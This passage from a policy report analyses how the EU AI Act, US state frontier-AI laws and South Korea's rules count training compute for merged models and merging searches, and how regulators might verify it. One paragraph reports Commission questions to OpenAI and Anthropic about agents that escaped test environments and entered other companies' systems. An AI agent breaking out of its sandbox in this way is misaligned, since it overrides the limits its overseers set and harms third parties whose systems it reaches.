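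The criterion also assumes one original model, whereas a merge has at least two parents. Suppose a base model took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. One company further trained a copy with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to make model A, and a second company further trained a copy with 2 × 10^23 FLOP to make model B. An outsider then merges A and B. If the parents' separate training counts as part of the modification, whether the merge meets the criterion depends on which model the outsider treats as the original.

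| Treated as the original | Its training compute (FLOP) | Further training that the merge brings in (FLOP) | Share of the original | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^23 | 6% | No |
| Model B | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 68% | Yes |
| The shared base | 2 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 85% | Yes |

The merged weights are identical in all three rows, and the Commission gives no rule for choosing among the rows. If the model with the largest mixing weight were treated as the original, a small change in the recipe could switch the original from A to B, because a search often gives the parents similar weights. If only the outsider's own computation counts as the modification, the choice makes no difference, because the share is close to zero in every row.

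A company may also merge its own model with one it has downloaded. It is the original provider of its own model, so developing that model further is not a downstream modification, but it is a downstream modifier of the downloaded one. The rule that everything from one large pre-training run is the same model does not settle how to treat the merged model when its two parents come from different runs.

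An outsider who does become a provider has duties that cover only the modification, so the documentation would describe the merging recipe and any new training data. If no training follows the merge, there may be no new data to describe. The 1,069 problems in the Sakana search helped to determine the final weights, but it is doubtful whether test questions count as training data. The duties are much heavier if the original model posed systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and its provider must notify the Commission.

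An outsider below the limit has none of a provider's duties for the merged model. The Commission's reasoning seems to be that the original provider can foresee the effect of smaller modifications when it assesses its own model's risks. That is plausible for a short fine-tuning run but much less so for a merge, since the maker of A would have to foresee what happens when someone combines it with B, which may not exist yet. For now, this affects few people. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* describes the limits as relatively high and says the Commission expects only a few modifiers to become providers.

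### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, require changes or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a large amendment to the Act, entered into force a few days earlier. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendment's most significant change was to the timetable for high-risk AI systems, a separate category from general-purpose models.

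Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. He is a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI models, and he takes the requests as a sign that the Office expects companies to have already checked whether their models count as general-purpose or as posing systemic risk. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), which dates the requests to 29 August, describes two groups of questions. One group concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

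On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture, and that formal investigations were possible. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* (2026), an account of the same interview, also quotes her as believing that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If that is right, a developer whose agents run searches may struggle to say how much compute the searches used, or whether any person learned from the results.

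These requests concern safety, copyright and incidents. As reported, none of them covers how a company calculated its training compute, so they do not show whether the Commission would count the compute spent on search. Punto Informatico reports in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (2026) that, according to a Commission official, the Commission will not apply the rules to a model during testing unless it gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Developers would therefore have no duties for rejected candidates that never leave the laboratory, but the official's remark does not settle whether the compute used for those candidates counts toward the total for the model that the developer releases.

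Under the transitional rules, providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats later versions from the same pre-training run as the same model, so it accepts that this period may also cover a new release. A developer who merges checkpoints from an older base in 2026 may therefore have until August 2027, even if the merged model is far more capable than the version on the market in 2025.

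In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including claims about compute use. A developer who notifies the Commission must describe how it estimated its compute, which could reveal whether it counted a search. A developer whose own method gives a total below 10^25 does not have to notify the Commission, so it would disclose its method only if the AI Office asked for its technical documentation. Many merged models are open-source, and the Act exempts developers of qualifying open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold from keeping that documentation.

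## What do American and other thresholds count?

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model in the same words. The threshold is 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". None of the definitions mentions merging or search. A developer that merges its own checkpoints very probably has to add up the compute used to train them, while someone who merges other people's models almost certainly has no duties under these laws. Whether compute used for search counts is unclear, more so than under EU law.

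### One definition in three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That total must include "computing for the original training run", any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". SB 53 does not define "material" or "preceding". Including integer operations could matter for a search, because developers often test models in a compressed form that uses integer arithmetic.

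New York's RAISE Act of December 2025 originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it also covered models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million. The distillation rule would have covered a model because of the model it was distilled from, even if its own training used little compute. It would not have covered a merge, which involves no distillation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026. They removed the cost test and the distillation rule, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition as taken almost word for word from California's.

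Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
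|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations, including later modifications | Same wording | Same wording |
| Frontier developer | Has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute | Same wording | "Trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using enough compute |
| Meaning of "person" | No definition in SB 53 | Includes groups acting in concert | Includes groups acting in concert |
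| Official route to changes | Department of Technology recommends new definitions every year | Office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules | State emergency agency can recommend changes in a yearly report |

The definition of a frontier developer matters as much as that of a frontier model, because the duties fall on the developer. In California and New York, a company or person qualifies only if the compute they have used or intend to use reaches the threshold. Suppose a company downloads an open model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^24. The result is a frontier model in all three states, but the company is not a frontier developer in California or New York, because it used only a hundredth of the required compute.

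In Illinois, a regulator could argue that the company trained a frontier model because the model's total compute, including the original run, exceeds the threshold. But "using computing power" more naturally refers to the power the company itself used, which gives the same result as in California. The drafters may have shortened the wording without meaning to change the rule.

### A developer merges its own checkpoints

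If every figure in the earlier example of four specialists were ten times larger, the shared base would take 8 × 10^25 operations and each specialist another 6 × 10^24. Each specialist's total would be 8.6 × 10^25, below the American threshold. The developer would then merge all four.

SB 53's wording fits this case well. Pre-training is the original training run, and the developer then fine-tuned a preceding foundation model four times. The merge totals 1.04 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model. The phrase "the original training run" supports counting the base once, since there was only one such run. Counting only the largest parent would leave out fine-tuning that the definition expressly includes.

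A court is unlikely to accept the argument that the definition excludes a merged model because nobody trained it. If that were right, a developer could take any model outside the law by averaging the last two checkpoints of its training run. The California Legislature also directed that SB 53 be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes".

It is less clear whether to count fine-tuning that had little or no effect on the released weights. Suppose the developer releases one of the four specialists and never merges them. A literal reading of "any" fine-tuning applied to the base would include the training of the other three and put the released specialist over the threshold. The main part of the definition should prevent this, because it refers to the compute used to train the model in question, and the other three contributed nothing to that model. But it doesn't settle whether to count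 the training of a parent that enters a merge with a mixing weight of 0.01.

### A developer merges open models made by others

Suppose an outsider downloads two unrelated open models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, and merges them. Together, the two training runs used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It is unclear whether the merged model is a frontier model, since the definition refers to one original run and one preceding model. Courts often read a singular noun in a statute as including the plural, and under that reading both runs would count.

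It is also unclear whose fine-tuning counts. Suppose a base model took 9 × 10^25 operations, company A fine-tuned it with 8 × 10^24, and company B fine-tuned A's version with 4 × 10^24. All the training together comes to 1.02 × 10^26, above the threshold. But the grammar also allows the words "the developer applies" to limit the later items to B's own work, and then the total is 9.4 × 10^25, below the threshold.

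Summaries of the law often leave unclear whose modifications count. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) refers to modifications "applied to the model", without saying by whom. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the total as cumulative compute from initial training and later fine-tuning or modifications, which is broadly accurate but reads as if everyone's fine-tuning counted.

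Neither question makes a practical difference to the outsider in California or New York. The outsider has trained nothing and has used only a few operations per weight, plus the compute for the tests, so it does not meet the definition of a frontier developer. The merge could therefore be a frontier model with no frontier developer. If the maker of a parent model is a frontier developer, it has duties for its own models, but nothing in SB 53 counts someone else's merge as one of its models. The California Legislature knew the law would leave such gaps, and accepted in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

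The case is harder when a company merges its own model with a downloaded one. Suppose its own model took 7 × 10^25 operations and the downloaded one took 5 × 10^25. The merged model may count as a frontier model because the total is 1.2 × 10^26, but the company itself used only 7 × 10^25, so it is not a frontier developer in California or New York. Illinois's definition lacks the words about what the person has used, so a regulator there would have a slightly better argument that the company is a frontier developer.

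The result could also change if the makers of the two models planned the merge together. New York and Illinois treat a group acting in concert as one person, so the group would have used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 has no such definition. It adds affiliates' revenue to a developer's own when it identifies large developers, but it does not mention affiliates' compute.

### A long search ends in a small change

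Suppose a developer has used 9.9 × 10^25 operations to train a 70-billion-weight model and several specialised versions of it. It then searches over merges of these models, testing each candidate on 80 million tokens. The winner's weights differ from the main model's by less than 1 percent on average, but it scores 65 percent on a difficult test, up from the main model's 60 percent. The total crosses the 10^26 threshold at about the 89,000th candidate if the tests count, but stays below it however long the search lasts if they don't.

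Such a small change in weights is probably a material modification if it clearly improves the model's abilities, though the developer could argue otherwise. SB 53 refers to fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other" material modifications, which implies that the first two are themselves material modifications. Both can change a model's behaviour a great deal while moving its weights only slightly. The law also addresses catastrophic risk, which depends on what a model can do.

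It is harder to say whether the tests are part of the "computing for" that modification. In ordinary English they are, because the developer ran them to find the modification. The mention of reinforcement learning supports this reading. The forward passes in which a model writes its practice answers are clearly computing for reinforcement learning, so the total cannot be limited to passes that calculate gradients.

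The opposing argument is that, under the main definition, the threshold applies to compute used to train the model, and the sentence on modifications only explains what that compute includes. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both forms of training, and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. On that reading, "other material modifications" means other kinds of training, which do not include testing merges.

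The arguments for and against counting the tests under SB 53 are close to evenly balanced. The case for counting them is weaker than under EU law, because SB 53 has no equivalent of the recital that covers any activity intended to enhance a model's capabilities. The case against is also weaker in one respect, because California has no list of exclusions that mentions model evaluations. If the search were an evolution strategy, the tests would be much easier to call training, as is also true under the EU's narrower definition.

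Rejected fine-tuning runs fit the wording better than tests do. If the developer had fine-tuned ten of the candidates and deleted them all, it would still have applied fine-tuning to a preceding foundation model. But these runs are again hard to fit under the main definition, because none of that compute trained the model the developer released.

### When the model is already above the threshold

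A company whose base model took 3 × 10^26 operations must publish a new transparency report if the search produces "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", however the total is counted. It must publish the report before or when it releases the model. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

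The three laws do not define "substantially modified" or tie it to compute. Each large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to qualify. A search that takes almost no compute but greatly improves a frontier model could therefore lead to a new report if the developer's test is based on capabilities, but not if it is based only on additional training.

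### Who could settle the doubts?

New York is best placed to clarify the definition because the office that administers the RAISE Act can adopt rules to implement it. These rules could state whether test compute counts, but they would apply only in New York.

California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes.

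### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that "high-performance" AI means systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute. Article 32 of the Act sets the safety duties for these systems, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

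Some English-language accounts, including the Stimson Center's and ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, mistakenly give South Korea's threshold in operations per second. In 2024, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* made the same mistake about the American federal threshold.

South Korea, unlike the American states, combines compute with other criteria. ZwillGen explains that a system must meet all of them, including that it represents state-of-the-art technology. This reduces the harm from overcounting, because a mediocre merge stays outside the rules even if adding up its parents' compute takes it past 10^26. It also makes undercounting worse, because a state-of-the-art merge below 10^26 fails the compute criterion and is excluded despite its quality. In the EU, the Commission can designate such a model. Asia News Network's *South Korea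 sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the Korean rules will apply to only a very limited set of advanced models.

The word "cumulative" suggests that later stages of training are added to the first, but it is unclear whether a base shared by several parents counts once, or whether tests count. The threshold also applies to systems, and one system can contain several models. An ensemble of three models trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP each might reach 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, although each model alone is well below the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count the three separately.

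South Korea's detailed rules were not final in August 2026. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that combines the compute threshold with risk-based criteria and sets out how companies should assess and reduce risks. On 24 August, the software industry group BSA asked the science ministry to wait until work on revising the Act was complete, in comments on a draft notice about carrying out the safety duties (*「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안*, 2026).

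### Rules that treat running a model as a separate matter

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, a revoked American executive order and the United Kingdom's emerging, non-statutory code of practice. Ansari says none of the three addresses inference, the running of a finished model. This is correct for the use of a model after release but too broad for a search before release, because EU law counts the forward passes that generate private synthetic data, which are technically inference. A rule's treatment of inference in general therefore does not determine whether it covers a search.

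### Earlier American rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report to the federal government models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It gave no method for adding up the compute of parent models or later modifications. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become responsible for the result as a new covered model. The bill classed copies with less fine-tuning, or with other changes, as derivatives.

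This approach would have suited some merges better than SB 53 does. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier version describes a "post-training modification" as changing a covered model's capabilities "by any means", including by combining the model with other software. That wording would apply to a merge with one covered parent, however little compute the merge took. It would not apply to a merge of the four specialists in the example above, because none was above the threshold before the merge.

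While SB 1047 was still pending, Harned warned in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that evolutionary model merging could make a model's training compute harder to determine. He also described a "mixture of agents", in which six open models worked from one another's answers and together scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o on a benchmark of chat responses. SB 53 would not add up the compute of those six models either, unless a court treated the combination as one trained model.

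### The regimes compared

The entries on parents and search give the most likely reading where the legal text does not settle the point.

| Regime | Threshold | Parents' compute | Search compute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Counts, with a shared base most likely counted once | Disputed, but probably counts | In force; Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
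| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Counts for a developer's own merges; unclear for other people's models | Unclear | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | Unclear, but the state can adopt rules | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | As in California, with slightly more doubt about outsiders | Unclear | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
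| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus other criteria | "Cumulative", but unclear for several parents | Unclear | In force since January 2026; a notice on safety duties was still a draft in August |
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | No rule | No rule | Revoked in 2025 |
| California, SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Descent from a covered model mattered more than the sum | No rule | Vetoed in 2024 |

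## Which counting rule would keep a threshold meaningful, and could anyone check it?

The Joint Research Centre study's proposal probably comes closer than any other published proposal to counting the compute that makes a merged model capable. It counts compute that changes the released weights, and a small change of wording would extend it to searches that use test scores to decide which candidates to try next. Other proposals count either all the compute a project uses or only pre-training compute, and for some merges the resulting totals differ by a factor of several hundred. Outsiders could check parts of any of these totals, but no method now in use would let them reliably determine how much compute a developer used for search.

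### Counting what changes the weights

Erben and colleagues presume that all computation counts if it directly contributes to parameter updates in the final model. When it is unclear whether a technique's compute should count, they include it if the computation either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates model-specific inputs that depend on the model's current state.

Their clearest example of the second kind is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program described earlier, whose search took roughly 540 times as many operations as its training. The search itself changed no weights, but the program then trained on the positions and moves the search produced. Those positions were useful because they suited the network as it was at that moment, and a different network would have learned much less from them. Erben and colleagues therefore count the search. They would leave out the compute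 used to generate reusable synthetic data, because a developer can store such data and train any number of models on it. They acknowledge, however, that the AI Act's recital suggests counting it.

They treat direct preference optimisation like AlphaGo Zero. The compute for the frozen copy's forward passes counts even if a developer runs them all in advance and saves the results, because the saved probabilities are useless for training any other model.

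The compute used to choose from a fixed list of checkpoints does not count. If a developer tests twenty saved checkpoints and releases the best, the tests update no parameters, so the answer to the first question is no. The answer to the second question is also no, because the scores are not used to make further changes.

An adaptive search such as Sakana's is harder to classify. Each batch's scores were specific to those candidates, would not help anyone merge other parents, and served as inputs for the next set of weights. Read literally, the answer to the second question is yes. But Erben and colleagues say the question covers "inputs for gradient updates", and their annex lets developers exclude outputs that never feed into a gradient calculation. Merging calculates no gradients, so on this reading the tests that produced the scores don't count.

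The reference to gradients looks more like a description of how training usually works than a deliberate exclusion of merging. The study counts AlphaGo Zero's search because its results had little value for any other model, and the same reasoning applies to the scores in a merging search. Erben and colleagues also say that developers should count the extra compute from inference techniques they build into the training pipeline, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best. If "gradient updates" were changed to "weight updates", adaptive merging searches and evolution strategies would count, but choosing from a fixed list would not.

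Some results would still be odd. A developer who tests 1,000 random recipes and keeps the best would count none of the tests, while one who tests 1,000 adaptively chosen recipes would count them all, although both use the same compute. The difference is partly justified because an adaptive search, unlike a random one, can build on earlier results. It is also unclear whether to count candidates tested after the eventual winner, since their scores had no effect on its weights. Counting the whole search would be simpler than tracing which scores influenced which recipe.

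### When is a candidate a discarded branch?

Erben and colleagues recommend leaving discarded branches out of the compute count. Developers often train experimental versions of a model to test an idea or see how it scales, and the researchers treat the lessons as general progress in the field, like insights from earlier research. The ten fine-tuned candidates in the opening example fit this description fairly well, because the developer deleted them and released a merge that did not depend on their training.

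The losing candidates in an adaptive search don't fit the definition of a discarded branch well. The developer deletes their weights too, but the algorithm uses their scores to choose later recipes. A score for one merge of three particular models is of little use to the field in general. If every losing candidate were treated as a discarded branch, 999 of the 1,000 Sakana tests would drop out of the count, including those that led the algorithm to the winner.

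A developer can count these tests by adding up the compute it used, as it does for a training run that took longer than planned. This doesn't require a consistent relationship between compute and output, which answers a stronger objection that comes from the study's discussion of synthetic data. A developer may generate 10 answers to get one good training example, or 100 with a stricter filter, so the number of examples doesn't show how much compute was used. Similarly, a search may find its best merge at the 40th candidate or the 900th, and the weights would be the same.

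### Counting the whole project

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, proposes a broader rule. Under their first principle, a developer counts all the compute it uses to develop a model, including data preparation and testing. They mention developers who train several models with different set-ups and keep the best, and those who repeatedly train and evaluate until a model meets their requirements. The principle clearly covers a merging search, whether or not it is adaptive, as well as rejected fine-tuning runs.

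The main argument for this approach is that any narrower rule rewards developers for moving compute into whatever category the rule leaves out. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure did not include training DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model from which V3 had learned. They criticize industry guidance that leaves out discarded branches on the same grounds. Erben and colleagues partly share this concern. They warn that every definition of cumulative compute gives developers a reason to prefer methods that comply with its wording but not its purpose.

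Casper and colleagues' exception for open resources covers only what a developer obtains free from someone else. They point out that it is hard to find out how much compute went into an open model, and that anyone can already use the abilities it provides.

Casper and colleagues propose a safeguard for cases where a developer publishes its own base model and then continues to work on it. The base model's training compute could still count if the developer released the model within about six months before starting the new project. "Developer" here includes organisations in a formal partnership, so partners could not split a project by passing open models to one another. The proposal leaves unresolved what to do when an open model has already crossed a threshold. Casper and colleagues note that modest further development can change such a model's abilities considerably, and point to the separate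 fine-tuning threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 as one possible approach.

They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, if the developer can justify the exemption in an auditable report. Choosing the checkpoint that most reliably refuses criminal requests might qualify, but a search that also rewards mathematics scores would not. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety and capability are often hard to separate, and safety techniques can make a model more capable.

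### How much larger would a whole-project total be?

Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) estimates how much of three companies' spending on research and development compute went to the final training runs of released models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
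|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Taken at face value, these shares mean that total R&D compute cost four to ten times as much as the final runs. That overstates the likely effect on any one model's total, because the spending also covers basic research and models the companies never released. The figures are also in dollars rather than operations, and experiments tend to use chips less fully than final training runs do. If OpenAI's other R&D work achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, its total R&D would have used 5.7 times as many operations as the final runs, instead of about ten times.

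The estimates are also rough. Excluding the Hailuo video models, whose training compute is uncertain, lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2 percent, with a plausible range from 6.4 to 23.5 percent. Epoch AI does not separate checkpoint search from other experiments, so the figures show how much compute a whole-project rule might add, but not how much of it would be search.

Lawmakers who adopted whole-project accounting would probably have to raise the thresholds, because a limit of 10^25 FLOP could otherwise cover models whose final training runs took only a few times 10^24 FLOP. A deeper problem is that the total would depend on how much of the exploration a company did itself. Epoch AI points out that a company which learns from its competitors what works can reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. Two companies might then release equally capable models with very different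 totals, and the one that did the original research would face legal duties that the other avoided.

### Counting only pre-training

Heim and Koessler would instead count only pre-training compute, mainly because scaling laws describe how performance depends on it. They argue that adding compute from later stages "lacks an empirical basis", because no comparable law relates performance to the combined total. They would account for later improvements when setting the threshold, and again when testing the improved model.

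A serious argument against counting search is that the operations used in a search are a poor guide to what it achieved. A model with 10^25 FLOP of pre-training has the same total as one with 5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 5 × 10^24 FLOP of tests on merges, but the first is probably more capable, because a search over a few settings soon stops improving. At smaller scales, the count understates what search achieves. The Sakana search brought a large gain with too little compute to change the total noticeably.

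The same problem now affects training itself. In a 2025 article written with contributors to Google DeepMind's AI Policy Perspectives newsletter, Epoch AI notes that pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when lawmakers drafted the AI Act. Since then, developers have used far more compute to train models to reason. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o with less than 10 percent additional compute. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and o1 scored 77 percent, though part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer.

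Epoch AI concludes that a simple sum of pre-training and later compute may become a steadily worse proxy. This supports Heim and Koessler's doubts about adding different kinds of compute, but it weakens their case for excluding all compute after pre-training. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest ratio of fine-tuning to pre-training compute they knew of in 2024 was 14 percent. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning-training compute was growing tenfold every three to five months in 2025 and could soon make up most of the total.

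The Frontier Model Forum takes a position between whole-project accounting and counting only pre-training. It excludes discarded versions, reasoning that the final model does not explicitly include information from them. This exclusion would probably cover losing candidates in a merging search, though the Forum does not discuss searches that use candidates' scores to guide later merges. It also suggests that if several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the developer should report only the best one in each six-month period, judged by benchmarks or the developer's own evaluation. A developer that had run a search would already know which variant was best, and the others might never appear in a report.

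### One merge under four rules

Suppose a company downloads three open models made by others. They share a base model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, and each had another 10^23 FLOP of specialist training. The company runs an adaptive search over 1,000 merges, each with 70 billion weights, and tests each one on 80 million tokens, using 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP in total. It also fine-tunes ten of the merges on a billion tokens each, using another 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP in total. None of the ten beats the best merge that wasn't fine-tuned, so the company releases that one.

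| Proposal | Parents' training | Tests during the search | Rejected fine-tuning | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | Pre-training only | No | No | 6 × 10^24 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Unclear for a merge with no joint training | Probably not | No | At most 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Erben and colleagues | Base once, plus specialist training | Unclear | No | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Casper and colleagues | No, because others released the models | Yes | Yes | 1.5 × 10^22 |

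Erben and colleagues' rule gives a total about 400 times the whole-project total. It counts the compute used to train the parent models but perhaps not the compute used in the search, while Casper and colleagues' rule counts the search but not the parents. If the company had made all the models itself, the totals would be almost the same, apart from any other experiments that the whole-project rule added.

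Counting the parents' training compute makes more sense for identifying capable models, because a total of 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP would make the merged model look far weaker than it is. Casper and colleagues' case for excluding open parents is strongest if the aim is to regulate what a developer adds to models that anyone can download. Even then, 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP is a poor measure of what the search added.

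The itemised reports they propose would be useful under any rule. A developer would list the compute for training, testing and rejected branches separately, and give its reasons for any exemption or estimate. A regulator could then see how much compute the search used, even if it did not count toward the threshold, and could recalculate the total if the rule changed.

### Small items and averaged estimates

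Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out techniques that together use less than 20 percent of total training compute, unless the regulator asks for them. They rounded this figure up from about 18 percent, the error that remains after taking the geometric mean of the two standard estimates. Nearly every published merging search uses far less than 20 percent, so developers would rarely need to track one in detail.

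The exemption saves paperwork, but it can also determine whether a model crosses the threshold. If a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for ordinary training and 2.2 × 10^24 for search and other minor techniques, the minor techniques are just under 20 percent of the total. Leaving them out lowers the total from 1.12 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues consider errors of this size tolerable because thresholds are meant to separate models by orders of magnitude.

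They are more concerned about techniques that have a large effect with little compute. Direct preference optimisation of Tülu 405B took about 1/80,000 of the model's original training compute but raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. They would therefore let a regulator ask for details of a technique even if it falls below the 20 percent limit. Merging searches may need the same treatment, but a regulator can ask about a search only if it knows or suspects that one took place.

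Averaging two compute estimates can put a model below the threshold even when its total compute is above it. Erben and colleagues want developers to estimate compute from hardware records and from the model's size and data, then compare the geometric mean of the two estimates with the threshold. Suppose training took 7 × 10^24 FLOP and an enormous search took the same amount. Hardware records covering both would give 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the estimate from size and data (6ND) would leave out the search and give 7 × 10^24. The geometric mean is 9.9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold of 10^25.

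The harmonic mean, recommended instead in the study's annex, gives 9.3 × 10^24. It would always stay below twice the training compute, however large the search became. Averaging suits two imperfect estimates of the same work. If only one estimate includes the search, the developer has to decide whether the search counts before averaging.

### What outside records can show

Regulators can begin by comparing the figures that developers report. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance, since honest estimates rarely differ by more than a factor of two. A search left out of 6ND would have to use more than nine times as much compute as the training to produce such a gap. A regulator could also estimate the compute itself from the energy used, which the AI Act requires developers to document. These comparisons can reveal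 inconsistencies, but they depend on information from the developer. To verify the compute directly, the regulator or someone it trusts would need access to the hardware.

Cloud companies' records of chip use are a more independent source, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of monitoring as possible today. Each company's records can include the hours spent on search, but they cover only its own machines and omit any that the developer owns. Erben and colleagues add that about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, and that a cloud company may belong to the same corporate group as the developer it is supposed to check.

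Even complete records would not show what the work was for. One simple sign of a large training run is a customer using tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network. A merging search does not need that arrangement, because each candidate model can run separately. Testing the candidates is also the same kind of computation as serving a model to customers.

Physical measurements have the same problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) report in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an external probe on one NVIDIA H200 chip could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy. Training was recognisable mainly by the optimizer's weight update. A fitness evaluation has neither this update nor a backward pass, so it would most likely look like inference.

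A different method compares the chip's activity with recordings of the work that its operator has declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that, in an experiment on a single chip, this method detected nearly all the training that did not match the declaration. The method does not need examples of forbidden work. But if an operator has declared that it is serving a model, tests of merged models may closely resemble the declared work. Neither experiment included a merging search.

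A meter built into a chip could count operations without recognising them. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they were made for debugging and do not resist tampering. The same review cites estimates that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A secure counter would fit the whole-project rule best, since a company working on one model could report nearly everything its chips did. A company with several models would still have to divide the total among them. Under Erben and colleagues' rule, someone would also have to separate adaptive tests from routine ones, and released branches from discarded ones.

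### Accounting for every chip-hour

Researchers working on international agreements have proposed a way to show what computing operations were used for. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a developer supplies verified records of all its workloads and shows that they add up to the full capacity of its data centres. If no combination of these workloads amounts to a training run above the threshold, the developer has shown that it did not carry one out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds a workload registry and partial re-running, in which a data centre trusted by both sides repeats some of the declared work to check that it took place.

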